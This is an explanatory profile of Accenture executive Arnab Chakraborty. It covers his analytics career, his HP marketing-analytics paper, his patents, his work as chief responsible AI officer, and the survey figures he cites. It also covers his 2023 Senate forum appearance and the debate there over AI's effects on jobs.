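# Arnab Chakraborty: career and work as Accenture's chief responsible AI officer

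## Education and career up to the responsible AI role

Arnab Chakraborty is an engineer and analytics executive at Accenture, a company that advises other businesses and builds and runs technology for them. Accenture made him its first chief responsible AI officer in May 2024, and he later also became co-chief executive of a data and AI joint venture between Accenture and the Australian telecoms company Telstra. LEADERS Magazine's *Responsible AI*, a profile and interview, reports that Accenture has 779,000 employees and clients in more than 120 countries.

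Responsible AI means the policies, tests and monitoring an organisation uses to try to keep its AI systems fair, safe, secure, explainable and lawful. For example, a bank might check whether its lending model turns away equally creditworthy applicants at different rates. Chakraborty came to this work from the commercial side. Before 2024 he had spent more than a decade in what is now Accenture's Data and AI practice, which sells data, analytics and AI work to clients. An earlier form of the practice was called Applied Intelligence. In the LEADERS interview he said the practice had 69,000 AI practitioners and had worked on more than 2,000 projects in generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code).

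Most public information about Chakraborty's career comes from speaker biographies and business-press profiles, which are not independent of one another. The same line, that he speaks analytics "fluently", appears in a 2014 profile reposted by the Indian analytics firm Fractal, in Analytics Insight's *Arnab Chakraborty* and in Informa Tech's *Arnab Chakraborty*, a speaker page for a September 2023 conference. Agreement among these sources is probably due to shared text more often than to independent checking. Bibliographies, patent files and award records are better evidence, where they exist.

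### Education and first jobs

Chakraborty's first degree is in mechanical engineering, from the National Institute of Technology Rourkela in eastern India. He also has an MBA in industrial management from the Indian Institute of Management Mumbai, which LEADERS Magazine lists under that name and Informa Tech under its older one, the National Institute of Industrial Engineering (NITIE). Informa Tech and Fractal both say he was a gold medallist there and holds a certificate in production and inventory management from APICS, an American professional body. None of these profiles gives a year for either degree.

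He began as an engineer designing power plants, according to Analytics Insight, and decided "very early" that he needed business training as well as technical training. The profile does not name the employer. It may have been Larsen & Toubro, an Indian engineering and construction group that Fractal lists among his former employers, but no source links the company to his power plant work. Fractal also lists the Indian IT company Wipro Technologies and then KPMG Consulting. He was a consultant at KPMG in the early 2000s, according to the trade news site GovConWire.

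Chakraborty's career began in 1999 or earlier, judging by the 2014 profile, which lists more than 15 years of experience, and a February 2024 profile, which lists more than 25. According to the 2014 profile, he also spent ten years at GE Capital and Hewlett-Packard (HP) before joining Accenture in November 2012. That leaves perhaps four or five years for Larsen & Toubro, Wipro and KPMG together, possibly including the MBA. Fractal calls those three jobs "leadership positions", but GovConWire's "consultant" is easier to believe for someone so early in his career.

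At GE he worked in the business that became Genpact, which ran back-office and analytical work from India for GE companies and later for outside clients. It trained a good part of the Indian analytics industry. By Fractal's count, six of the ten people on a 2014 list of the country's leading analytics figures had come from it or another GE subsidiary. According to Analytics Insight, Chakraborty first saw at GE how data could affect a company's revenue and costs. None of the profiles gives the date he left for HP, but he was its director of global analytics by 2011. In a talk in Bangalore that year, he explained how HP combined billions of transaction records with other data about its 14 million US consumers to see what they bought and to guide its marketing and sales. SSON, a trade network for outsourcing managers, summarised the talk in its report *I6 India 2011*.

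### The HPDirect.com paper

Chakraborty's best-documented work before Accenture is a journal article about HPDirect.com, the site through which HP sold computers, printers and supplies directly to consumers. *Hewlett Packard* (Tandon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2013) appeared in *Interfaces*, a journal of operations research (the use of mathematical models to make practical decisions). Chakraborty is the second of ten authors, after Rohit Tandon, who ran HP's global analytics organisation.

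The article deals with three successive problems for an online shop: attracting visitors, selling to them, and having the goods in stock when they order.

For the first, HP's team wanted to know what drives visits. Graves and Milne (2013), in *Introduction*, the editors' preface to the issue that carried the paper, name the methods. One was multiple linear regression, which estimates how much a quantity changes with each of several causes at once. In general form:

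visits = a + b₁ × (first driver) + b₂ × (second driver) + … + error

The drivers might be spending on email and search advertising, and each coefficient b estimates the extra visits associated with one more unit of that driver while the others stay fixed. HP combined this with ARIMA models, which forecast a series from its own past values and past forecasting errors. Another model then recommended how to divide the marketing budget. It used linear programming, a technique for finding the best allocation within fixed limits, and results from Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs to see how much the outcome varies.

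The second problem was whom to approach, about which product, when, and through which channel, for example email or printed advertising. Here *Hewlett Packard* relies on Bayesian modelling and Markov chains. Bayesian modelling starts from a base rate and revises it as evidence comes in:

P(buys | evidence) = P(evidence | buys) × P(buys) / P(evidence)

Suppose that 2% of customers buy a printer in a given month, and that 30% of those buyers had looked at printers online the week before, compared with 6% of everyone else. A customer who has just looked at printers then has about a 9% chance of buying one. That is low, but it is more than four times the base rate, which makes it useful to a marketing department with a limited budget.

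A Markov chain adds time by modelling how a customer moves among a few states. It assigns a probability to each move, assuming that the probability depends only on the customer's current state and not on earlier ones. The figures in the table below are also invented, not HP's. Each row shows the probabilities of where a customer in that state will be a week later.

| This week | Inactive next week | Browsing next week | Buying next week |
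|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Browsing | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Buying | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Someone browsing now has a 20% chance of buying next week and an 8% chance of buying the week after. The 8% is the sum of two routes: browsing again and then buying (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06), and buying in both weeks (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). An inactive customer has no chance of buying next week and a 4% chance of browsing next week and then buying the week after. On these numbers, a shop should send its offer to the browser at once and give the inactive customer a reason to visit first. It can also compare channels by estimating one table for people who received an email and another for people who received a catalogue.

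HP also used a third method, discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted mix of customer characteristics that best separates one group from another, such as buyers from non-buyers. *2012 Edelman Finalist Hewlett Packard*, a summary by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, credits the combined targeting system with doubling the rate at which customers went on to buy and raising order sizes by up to 30%.

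The warehouse came last. HP needed to forecast orders because too much stock ties up money and too little delays deliveries. It built a hybrid model that used time-series analysis to pick up repeating patterns and regression to pick up the effect of known causes. Combining them makes sense because last month's sales don't reflect a promotion planned for next week.

The paper's headline figure is $117 million, which Graves and Milne give as additional sales from 2009 to 2011, or about $39 million a year. The abstract of *Hewlett Packard* has the more careful wording that the methods "helped to generate" the money. The figure got an outside check, because the competition HP had entered sends volunteer verifiers to question the analysts, the people who use their work and the client's management. That is much more scrutiny than most corporate claims receive, but it is weaker evidence than an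 experiment. Graves and Milne report only the total for HP, whereas for another entry that year, a hotel group's pricing system, they report that hotels that followed the recommended prices earned 2–4% more than hotels that did not.

SSON reported in 2011 that HP's online sales had doubled in three years "as a direct result" of the analytics. But worldwide e-commerce had tripled between 2004 and 2009, from $160 billion to $481 billion, according to INFORMS. Some of HP's growth would surely have happened without the analytics.

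### The Edelman award

Chakraborty's profiles often call him an Edelman laureate, after the Franz Edelman Award, the main international prize for applied operations research. The title is correct, but everyone who writes a finalist paper becomes a laureate and receives a medal, according to INFORMS's *Franz Edelman Laureates*. HP was one of six finalists in April 2012 with its HPDirect.com project, and the delivery company TNT Express won. Upwardly Global, a nonprofit whose board Chakraborty joined, refers to "the Franz Edelman Laureate award", which a reader could reasonably take for first prize.

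HP did win the Edelman Award in 2009, but for other work. INFORMS (2009) describes two tools for managing HP's large product range, one that screened proposed products by their likely return after the cost of added complexity, and one that picked out a core set of products covering as many orders as possible.

In 2014 Analytics India Magazine named Chakraborty one of the ten most influential analytics leaders in India. The list is available in KDnuggets' *10 Most Influential Analytics Leaders in India* (2014). By 2023 Informa Tech's speaker page had broadened the claim to the ten most influential "globally". In Eventible's *Arnab Chakraborty*, a first-person biography, he limits the claim to India.

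### The patents

LEADERS Magazine credits Chakraborty with 10 patents in machine learning, Informa Tech and Upwardly Global credit him with more than 10, and Analytics Insight says "several". None of the four lists the patents.

The records support a smaller number. Trea's *Arnab D. CHAKRABORTY*, a page on a patent database, lists eight granted US patents, but it plainly combines several people with similar names. Three of the eight are for a circuit that protects USB connections and belong to the chipmaker Cypress. Others belong to Qualcomm, the software company Intuit and the Indian Institute of Science. Only two belong to Accenture, "Core network analytics system" (2018) and "Video analytics device" (2020). The page also lists a 2017 Accenture application on predicting incidents in network services.

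The 2018 patent is a fair sample of what Accenture's analysts were building at the time. *Core network analytics system* (Kant, Shingari and colleagues, 2018) describes how to predict faults in a telecom company's core network, the backbone that links its local networks. Such a network can produce thousands of alarms, but few come before a real fault. The system uses past alarms and faults to find which variables predicted trouble, and turns them into rules. It then applies the rules to new alarms and estimates whether a given device will fail within a set period, about 24 hours or less in one version of the claim. If it predicts a failure, it can automatically disconnect the device from the network and power up others.

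That patent lists ten inventors, including an "Arnab D. Chakraborty" of Bangalore. He is very likely the same man, since the name, employer and field all match, but nothing in the file confirms it. The total of 10 patents could still be right. Companies often patent one invention in several countries, and this one began with applications in India and Europe, so a handful of inventions might yield ten patents. On the US record alone, only two patents are well supported.

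### Accenture from 2012

Chakraborty joined Accenture in November 2012, according to GovConWire, a couple of months before the HPDirect.com paper appeared in print. By early 2014 he was a managing director in Accenture Analytics. According to Fractal, he was global lead for industry analytics there and headed the big data work, a post that his later biographies leave out.

He next ran the analytics and AI business in Austria, Switzerland and Germany, across all industries. His biography in Eventible mentions work with the Technical University of Darmstadt and DFKI, Germany's national AI research centre, which may date from this time. He then moved to San Francisco to lead Applied Intelligence on the US West Coast, and was also responsible worldwide for building AI business with the large cloud-computing companies. Analytics Insight profiled him in that job, just after Accenture had opened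 a studio in the city for building AI prototypes with clients and start-ups. Applied Intelligence then sold automation, analytics and AI, which Accenture called the "3As".

His last post before responsible AI covered North America, but sources differ on its scope. MWC Barcelona's speaker biography, *Arnab Chakraborty*, describes him as leading the Data and AI business for the whole region. Asian American Business Roundtable's *Arnab Chakraborty* (2024) gives the role as "Data and AI Network & Programs in North America", which sounds narrower. The sources agree on the order of his jobs but don't give the years. Informa Tech still listed him as West Coast lead in September 2023, and by 12 February 2024 the Asian American Business Roundtable listed him as Accenture's global responsible AI lead, living in Chicago. Either he held the North America post for a few months at most or, more likely,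 Informa Tech was using an old biography.

Outsource Accelerator's *Accenture appoints first Chief Responsible AI Officer*, a trade report on the 2024 appointment, wrongly calls Chakraborty a "20-year veteran" of Accenture's data and AI practice. He had been at the company for eleven and a half years. The reporter may have mistaken the length of his whole career, which GovConWire gave as over two decades, for his time at Accenture.

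## Appointment as chief responsible AI officer and his advice to companies

Chakraborty led Accenture's responsible AI work for at least six months before the company created the post of chief responsible AI officer. The HR Policy Association, which counts Accenture as a member, listed him as the company's global responsible AI lead at a US Senate forum on 1 November 2023. This is consistent with a 2024 interview with the analyst firm HFS Research, in which he said Accenture had asked him to take on the role seven or eight months earlier. Accenture (2024) named him its first chief responsible AI officer on 14 May 2024, with immediate effect.

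The post is in the Data and AI practice, and chief executive Julie Sweet sponsors it directly. Much of the job concerns clients. Accenture announced the appointment in a press release about helping clients use generative AI. In the same release, it listed services it planned to sell them, including advice on policy and risk and monitoring of their AI. According to LEADERS Magazine, Chakraborty also oversees partnerships with technology companies and research partnerships, which at Accenture include those with Stanford, MIT and the World Economic Forum.

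His other duty is to oversee Accenture's own use of AI. Accenture's *From compliance to confidence*, a report he co-wrote, describes a steering committee where he sits with the chief technology officer, the general counsel and the head of Data and AI. A board audit committee gets regular progress reports. He also helps sell similar oversight to clients. He can advise them from experience, but Accenture uses its own programme as a sales example, so it has a reason to describe the programme favourably. The general counsel and the audit committee are probably the main safeguard, since selling AI services isn't their job.

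### Accenture's own programme

Accenture first added AI commitments to its Code of Business Ethics in 2017, and a company-wide programme followed in 2022. Under the programme, Accenture lists where it uses AI and for what, rates the risk of each use, takes steps to reduce that risk, and monitors the system after it goes live. Accenture says in a case study that it applies seven principles, such as fairness and accountability, to its internal systems and client work. It also developed compulsory ethics training for the 30,000 employees most directly involved with AI.

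*From compliance to confidence* reports that Accenture screened thousands of AI uses in a year. The company places itself at the third of four stages of maturity and says no company has reached the fourth. All of this is Accenture's own account, and it describes effort more than results. It includes no count of the uses Accenture changed or stopped, or of the faults monitoring caught.

### The five steps

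Chakraborty gave HFS Research five steps for putting responsible AI into practice, which he said Accenture had learned from its own programme. In a hypothetical example, a furniture shop could follow them when introducing a chatbot to answer customers' questions about deliveries and refunds.

The shop first sets its own standards. It might decide that the chatbot must tell customers it is a machine, may explain the refund policy but not grant refunds, and may answer wrongly at most 2% of the time.

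Next, the shop finds all the AI it already uses and rates the risk of each system. Chakraborty says a company that asks around about its AI and gets five different answers doesn't have a good grasp of it. The shop may discover that its marketing team has been renting a second chatbot from a supplier. It rates delivery questions as low risk and refund questions as higher risk, because a wrong answer about a refund can cost a customer money and leave the shop liable.

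The third step is testing, which Chakraborty insists should use software and not only a questionnaire. Suppose the shop tries 1,000 questions with known answers, 800 in English and 200 in Spanish. The chatbot gets 8 of the English questions wrong (1%) and 12 of the Spanish ones (6%). Its overall error rate of 2% meets the standard, but Spanish speakers get wrong answers six times as often as English speakers, which the shop should fix before launch.

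The fourth step is to monitor the live system for drift, which can take two forms. Data drift means that the inputs change. If the chatbot is wrong on 1% of delivery questions and 5% of refund questions, and refunds make up a tenth of all questions, then:

overall error = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

After Christmas, refunds might rise to half of all questions. The error rate would then rise to 3%, above the shop's limit, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Model drift, by contrast, means the system gets worse at the same questions, for example because the shop has shortened its refund period and the chatbot still quotes the old one.

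Last, the shop looks at effects on its workforce, the environment, security and privacy. It asks what happens to call-centre staff who are left with the angry calls after losing the easy ones, how much energy the chatbot uses, and whether a customer can trick it into revealing someone else's address. The shop has to settle the address question before launch, and Chakraborty wants all these checks built in from the start, though he lists them fifth.

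David Cushman, the HFS interviewer, objected that this is a lot to ask of a company before it knows whether a pilot is worth anything. Chakraborty replied that companies should build the standards and tests on the older AI they already run, then extend them to generative AI, a step he called a "lighter lift". The first few pilots would go through the process, and the company would use what it learned on the hundreds that follow. This is a good answer for a bank that has used credit models for years, but it's less help to a company whose first AI system is a chatbot.

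Accenture soon sold the steps as a product, the Accenture Responsible AI Platform, which Amazon (2024) announced on 22 August 2024. The platform runs on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and its five offerings match the five steps almost exactly. Clients can use it to assess their readiness and to screen AI uses for risk against data from several industries. Accenture tuned it for systems on Amazon's cloud, so a company that also runs AI elsewhere may need other tools for those systems.

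The announcement introduces the product with the statistic that only 2% of companies have fully operationalised responsible AI, Accenture's term for putting it into practice throughout the organisation. Accenture sells a way to close the gap it reports, so the figure needs checking.

### Where the 96% and 2% come from

Chakraborty usually pairs the 2% with another figure, 96%. He told HFS Research that when Accenture asked executives about addressing the risks of generative AI, 96% called it a top priority. Accenture then asked how far they had put responsible AI into practice, and the number "came down from 96% to 2%". He later gave LEADERS Magazine nearly the same two figures.

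Accenture's published research doesn't support the first half. *Reinvention in the age of generative AI* (Azagury, Ashraf and colleagues, 2024), an Accenture report, gives 96% as the share of organisations that support some level of government regulation of AI, based on a survey of senior executives dated October 2023. The 2% comes from Accenture's AI CEO survey in August and September 2023. The two numbers come from unrelated questions in separate surveys, so they don't show a fall from 96% to 2%. Accenture's own case study describes the 96% correctly. Unless Accenture has another survey with the same two results, Chakraborty has been misquoting his company's research.

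The 96% figure probably comes from a survey of 2,207 executives in 13 countries. Fierce Sensors' *Accenture survey* and Börsen-Zeitung's *Executives captivated by AI* both describe an Accenture survey of that size. Börsen-Zeitung also reports that 97% of the executives expected generative AI to transform their companies, and Azagury and colleagues attribute that result to the October survey.

Chakraborty quotes the 2% figure correctly, but little evidence supports it. Azagury and colleagues give no sample size or definition of "fully operationalised", and the companies assessed themselves. In the same report, 31% expected to reach that stage within 18 months, a period that ended in early 2025. In July 2026, Accenture's advice page *Make responsible AI pervasive and systematic in the enterprise*, which names Chakraborty as leader, still showed both numbers, with the 31% as a forecast for the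 "next 18 months".

### The Accenture–Stanford survey

A separate survey that Accenture ran with Stanford University in early 2024 provided a more careful measurement. Accenture describes the sample as 1,000 companies in 19 industries and 22 countries. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method in full. Four of its seven authors work at Accenture and three at Stanford. The paper gives a slightly different number of countries but uses the same data.

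The survey covered only companies with annual revenue of about $500 million or more, and it focused on those that had identified AI risks or expected AI regulation within five years. Senior executives answered anonymously. Reuel and colleagues scored each company from 0 to 100 on two scales. The organisational scale covers plans and structures, such as risk assessment, procurement rules and staff training. The operational scale covers the safeguards a company actually runs, for example tests for bias:

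operational score = 100 × (safeguards fully in operation) / (safeguards relevant to the company's risks)

A company with 20 relevant safeguards, 12 in full operation and 8 still on trial, scores 60. The top level starts at 87.5, so this company would need 18 of the 20 in full operation to reach it.

On the organisational scale, 9% of companies reached the top level, compared with 0.8% on the operational scale, where the average score was only about 35. No company reached the top level on both. Reuel and colleagues warn that organisations may therefore look more prepared to handle AI responsibly than they are.

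The scoring is harsh in giving no credit for half-finished safeguards, but generous in other ways. Companies rated themselves and answered only about safeguards for risks they had already named, so they lost no points for overlooking a risk. Accenture reports that companies named 4.4 of 13 possible risks on average and thinks most are underestimating their exposure. The results also depend heavily on the question asked, as 76% of companies in the same survey said they had fully operationalised their governance model, meaning the structures and policies that guide their AI work.

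Later figures vary just as much. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation*, a playbook written with Accenture, reports that less than 1% of organisations have fully operationalised responsible AI "in a comprehensive and anticipatory manner". That wording resembles the top level of the Stanford scale, so the figure is probably the 2024 result repeated rather than a new measurement. Accenture's competitors report higher numbers. BCG found in 2025 that 85% of respondents were implementing responsible AI, up from 52% in 2022, but that the share with fully mature frameworks had risen only slightly from 16%. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) reports that a third of companies have responsible controls for their current AI models. These firms sell similar advice, so they aren't neutral either. Chakraborty is right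 that many more companies have started on responsible AI than have finished, but the 2% figure is far too exact.

### Self-regulation

Chakraborty advises companies to write their own rules for AI before the law requires them, because their AI is already in use and laws take years and differ between countries. A company that waits may harm customers in the meantime, and it then has to build tests, monitoring and an inventory of its AI systems by a deadline. If it starts early, it only has to adjust them when a law arrives. He also thinks policymakers can learn what is practical from working standards.

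He offers Accenture as an example, saying it wrote its AI policy and standards before the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission published in April 2021. Accenture's 2017 ethics commitments came before the draft and its company-wide programme came after it, so his claim is correct only if the policy and standards date from between 2017 and April 2021.

This is sensible advice for preparing for regulation, but it would be a weak substitute for regulation, because a company has little reason to enforce a rule on itself when breaking it harms someone else. In a recorded discussion with him that Accenture published, Cathy Li of the World Economic Forum similarly noted that market aims may not match the public interest. Many companies also think the job belongs to others. In the Stanford survey, 88% of companies held the developers of the underlying models responsible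 for reducing generative AI's risks. The 96% he quotes, correctly read, means that nearly all the executives surveyed wanted at least some government regulation.

The Stanford survey found that companies more exposed to regulation scored lower on both scales. Regulation might hinder companies, but regulated companies might equally have harder problems to solve. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

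### A dedicated officer

Chakraborty also argues that responsible AI should be someone's whole job. Boards are asking chief executives how they manage the risks of AI, and an executive who handles the subject as a "plus-one" to other duties will tend to put those duties first. A dedicated officer has time to follow a system from first proposal to daily use, and the board knows whom to ask when it fails. He acknowledges that the right arrangement depends on how advanced a company's use of AI is.

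He told HFS Research that Accenture was probably the first in its industry to create the post, and that such roles would start to appear over the next 12 to 18 months. But in the Stanford survey, which finished before his appointment, 25.2% of companies already reported a dedicated responsible AI role at the most senior level. Bain's *Adapting your organization for responsible AI* reports that nearly a quarter of the Fortune 20, the largest US companies by revenue, have a single responsible AI leader, and gives Microsoft as an example. Cushman was less sure that the title would last. He compared it to the chief digital officer, a post that companies once created to show they took the subject seriously and that he thought had since become less common.

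### Responsible AI as a business advantage

Chakraborty's most frequent argument to companies is commercial. He told HFS Research that many companies can't get generative AI beyond the pilot stage because they lack the controls to use it widely. In LEADERS Magazine he compared AI to aviation, where passengers board because they trust the safety checks. On this view, controls help a company approve new systems faster and make staff and customers more willing to use them. He therefore wants AI to be part of a company's main plans. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Accenture exec gets real on transformation*, quotes his advice that the data and AI strategy "is the business strategy".

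The first part has some support. In the Stanford survey, companies named possible harms (43%) and data and privacy concerns (39%) as obstacles to generative AI more often than budgets (27%) or difficulty with scaling (26%). Accenture's *Thrive with responsible AI* (2024), research done with Amazon, reports that 74% of surveyed companies had paused AI projects in the past year because of risks. But companies face obstacles besides poor controls. In another Accenture survey, 48% of business leaders said they lacked enough good data for their generative AI projects.

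The evidence that responsible AI raises profits is much weaker. Chakraborty told LEADERS Magazine it was known "with certainty" that companies get better results when they build in responsible AI from the start. Accenture's main figure is an 18% rise in AI-related revenue for a company that reaches the top stage of maturity, but this is an average of executives' guesses, and Accenture found that no company had reached that stage. PwC (2025), which also advises companies on AI, found that 58% of executives say responsible AI improves return on investment and efficiency, but this too is opinion. Even if companies with better controls did earn higher profits, the profits might have come first, because successful companies can afford better controls.

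## Statements on work and regulation, and roles outside Accenture

Chakraborty has also presented Accenture's views on AI to lawmakers. In his best-known appearance, he spoke at a US Senate meeting about AI and work on 1 November 2023, six months before Accenture gave him his present title.

### The Senate forum

The meeting was the third of nine AI Insight Forums, which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held with three other senators that autumn. The senators invited outside experts to private sessions meant to supplement the Senate's committee hearings. They explain in a U.S. Senate roadmap on AI that they acted as moderators and wanted the guests to challenge one another candidly.

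*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists fifteen guests at the third forum: five union leaders, four company executives, three academics and three people from think tanks. The other three executives came from Microsoft, Mastercard and the jobs site Indeed. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, Schumer (2023) set aside one hour for the risks to workers, such as job loss and surveillance, and one hour for the opportunities. Even if the senators never spoke, each guest had about eight minutes on average, so the written statements are a much fuller record of what the guests thought.

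LEADERS Magazine wrongly dates this meeting to 2024. Schumer's remarks are dated 2023, and Axios (2023) listed Chakraborty among the speakers the day before. Accenture called him a "member" of the forum when it announced his appointment, and GovConWire and Pradhan, in another trade report, repeated the word. It wrongly suggests a standing panel that advises the Senate. The senators invited different guests to each session, and Miller counted only two speakers in the whole series who attended more than once. Chakraborty's later biographies, including MWC Barcelona's, correctly describe him only as having spoken to the forum.

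At the meeting, Chakraborty discussed how AI could automate and standardise the reports that customer-service staff write after calls, according to the HR Policy Association. The association also noted that the senators were more interested in opportunities than in job losses. The union leaders did not share that emphasis. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United wanted employers to be required to show that their AI is safe, and nurses to have a legal right to bargain over it.

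### Accenture's written statement

Accenture submitted the written statement in its own name (Accenture, 2023), so it shows the position Chakraborty represented, but he may not have drafted it himself. Its main claim is that people will do their jobs with help from generative AI, rather than robots doing the jobs for them.

The main example is customer service. Accenture divided most of a representative's work into 13 tasks. It expected four to stay mainly human, while AI could automate another four and help people do the remaining five better. Accenture also identified five new tasks that the technology would create. For example, a language model can summarise a call from its transcript, which saves the representative time and gives the company uniform summaries that it can search for common complaints. Accenture wanted a person to check the AI's output because it is sometimes wrong. Accenture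 said its clients were more interested in this kind of improvement than in automating the representative's job away.

The statement also draws on a larger study that Accenture published with the World Economic Forum in September 2023, covering more than 19,000 tasks in 867 occupations. Language-based tasks take up about 62% of working time in those occupations. Accenture rightly warned the senators not to read this as 62% of jobs disappearing. The figure counts all work that involves language, such as a nurse calming a frightened patient, whether or not AI could do it alone. The study therefore sorted language tasks by whether they had high potential for automation, high potential for augmentation, or little potential for either.

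The results vary widely by occupation. Office clerks spend 81% of their time on tasks that AI could automate, compared with 70% for management analysts, an occupation that includes many consultants, and 68% for telemarketers. But the study classed all the working time of insurance underwriters as open to augmentation.

But a company can cut jobs without automating any job completely. Suppose that a representative's four automatable tasks take 30% of the working day, the five augmentable ones 40% and the four human ones 30%. AI takes over the first group and makes the second a quarter faster:

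time needed for the same calls = 0 + (0.75 × 40%) + 30% = 60% of the old time

Accenture's example gives the number of tasks but not how long each one takes or how much more service customers would want. In a hypothetical call centre with 100 representatives, 60 could now answer the same calls, and the five new tasks might occupy another 15. The other 25 would keep their jobs only if better or cheaper service brought in enough extra work.

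Accenture responds that new work will appear. It points out that 60% of today's job titles did not exist in 1940, and that 60% of organisations in its own survey expected to hire more people and retrain existing staff for AI roles. It also says it spends $1 billion a year on training and apprenticeships and fills a fifth of its entry-level roles in North America with apprentices.

The statement ends with four requests to government:

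- policies that encourage innovation while reducing the biggest risks
- significant investment in research and development
- a workforce with the skills to build AI and work alongside it
- a national data policy, so that companies don't spend decades in legal battles over data

These are very general. Accenture named no bill, agency or sum of money. It wanted training for workers but asked for no support for people who lose their jobs in the meantime. It told the senators that 96% of executives support some level of government regulation of AI. Chakraborty later appears to have misquoted this figure as the share who call AI risk a top priority.

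### Acemoglu and Korinek

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, wanted much the same future as Accenture but didn't expect companies to choose it. Acemoglu (2023), in *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum*, argued that generative AI is unusually well suited to helping workers. For example, an electrician could diagnose a rare fault with a tool that draws on thousands of similar cases. He thought the industry was heading towards automation and surveillance instead, because many companies are under pressure to cut costs quickly, the largest technology firms make their money from automation tools and advertising, and developers measure progress by whether AI matches people rather than whether it is useful to them.

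His evidence was mostly about earlier technology. He estimates that automation accounts for 50–70% of the rise in wage inequality between demographic groups in the United States. On AI itself, he cited a 2022 study of the late 2010s, which found that workplaces with many tasks AI could automate adopted it early and cut back their hiring at the same time. Accenture based the opposite view on what its clients said they wanted. That evidence has some value because Accenture sees many companies, but a client may sincerely want better service and still hire fewer people once the software works.

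Acemoglu therefore asked for policies that would change what companies find profitable. He wanted public funding for AI that complements workers, clearer property rights over data, and limits on workplace surveillance. He also wanted to even out taxes, which he put at 25–30% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software.

Accenture's analysis covered what language models could do in 2023. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thought that time might be a "honeymoon period" before much more capable systems arrived. In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, Korinek (2023) gave each of three scenarios a probability of at least 10%. In the first, AI resembles electricity or the steam engine, and new jobs replace old ones. In the second, AI matches human abilities across all work in 20 years. In the third, it matches them across all cognitive work within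 five years.

Korinek also replied to the argument from history. He agreed that new jobs have always appeared, but said that every new job is a new combination of abilities people already have. If machines acquire all those abilities, they can do the new jobs too, and wages for cognitive work would tend to fall towards the cost of running the AI. On this view, it isn't very reassuring that most of today's job titles are newer than 1940.

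He asked for a commission to study the scenarios and for a government plan, within 12 months, to reform taxes and the safety net. He also proposed a "seed UBI", a very small universal payment meant to get the payment system built so that the government could raise the amount quickly if AI displaced large numbers of workers. This is a sensible precaution because it costs little if the first scenario turns out to be right.

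AI has since become much more capable, as Korinek thought it might. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, revised November 2026), Dominski, Boes and Lee had language models rate the same work tasks against successive generations of AI. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how much time AI could save, how much of the task it could finish alone, and how little of the task people still do better. The share of tasks scoring 50 or more rose from 8% with the first chatbots to 41% with AI agents, which carry out work in many steps by themselves. Accenture's count of four automatable tasks in customer service is probably well out of date.

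Other guests were more relaxed than either economist. Strain (2023), of the American Enterprise Institute, called fears of technological unemployment overblown. Robert Atkinson, who runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, went further. In ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With* (2023), he objects to the idea, favoured by both Accenture and Acemoglu, that AI should complement workers and not eliminate jobs. He argues that if Americans had always thought that way, they would still employ elevator operators, and wages would be lower. He also disputes the claim that the tax code favours machines, on the grounds that companies can deduct wages immediately but must spread deductions for equipment over several years. That doesn't refute Acemoglu, whose figures cover the total tax on each, including payroll taxes, not the timing of deductions.

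Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, concluded from the meeting that government should set guardrails against job displacement, spend more on science and technology training, and support immigration by skilled workers. His recommendations included Accenture's request for training but not Korinek's universal payment.

### Customer-service and clerical jobs since 2023

Accenture has been right so far that AI would not cause mass unemployment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied US payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% from November 2022 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the rest. This left it 19% lower in the exposed occupations than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10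 = 0.81). Companies mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. Acemoglu drew the same distinction. ADP Research, part of the company that supplied the payroll data, named customer support as one of the affected fields. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap between exposed and other occupations. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT.

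Dominski and colleagues' findings are more relevant to the jobs in Accenture's statement. They used the US government's monthly household survey to compare early 2023 with early 2026, and they too found no significant change in total employment. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of extra AI exposure, which is roughly the gap between an average office job and an average computing job. Office and administrative support contributed 42% of that estimate, including about a quarter of the total from customer-service representatives, while computing jobs contributed 2%. The fall was concentrated among young people without a degree. The 8% depends heavily on the first half of 2026, since comparisons ending in 2025 give 3–5%, and this study doesn't prove causation either. Still, customer-service representatives, the example Accenture used to reassure the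 Senate, are among the occupations where employment of young workers has fallen most. Accenture's statement covers how AI changes a representative's work, but the problem seems to be that fewer young people are getting the job.

### The AI Governance Alliance

Chakraborty's other policy work has been with the World Economic Forum, which launched its AI Governance Alliance in June 2023 to bring together companies, governments and researchers. According to Pradhan's report on Chakraborty's appointment, he helped shape the Alliance. LEADERS Magazine reports that he led discussions on responsible AI at the Forum in 2024.

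Cathy Li, the Forum's head of data and AI, described the partnership in a discussion with Chakraborty for Accenture. By then the Alliance had more than 390 member organisations, and Accenture worked on its governance and regulation track, which produces practical guidance for policymakers. Li said the Forum would soon publish a "360" framework for governing generative AI. The Forum had already worked with Accenture on the 2023 jobs study, and a playbook on responsible AI followed. Li described Accenture's part in this work but didn't say what Chakraborty himself had contributed.

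Chakraborty told Li that 80% of the executives in Accenture's survey with Stanford thought reducing the risks of generative AI was the sole responsibility of the companies that supply the underlying models. The research paper on that survey gives the share that held model developers responsible as 88%. Li thought this view was immature. She said a general-purpose model is most useful to a company once the company has trained it further on its own data inside its own secure systems, and that the supplier is then no longer solely responsible for how the model behaves.

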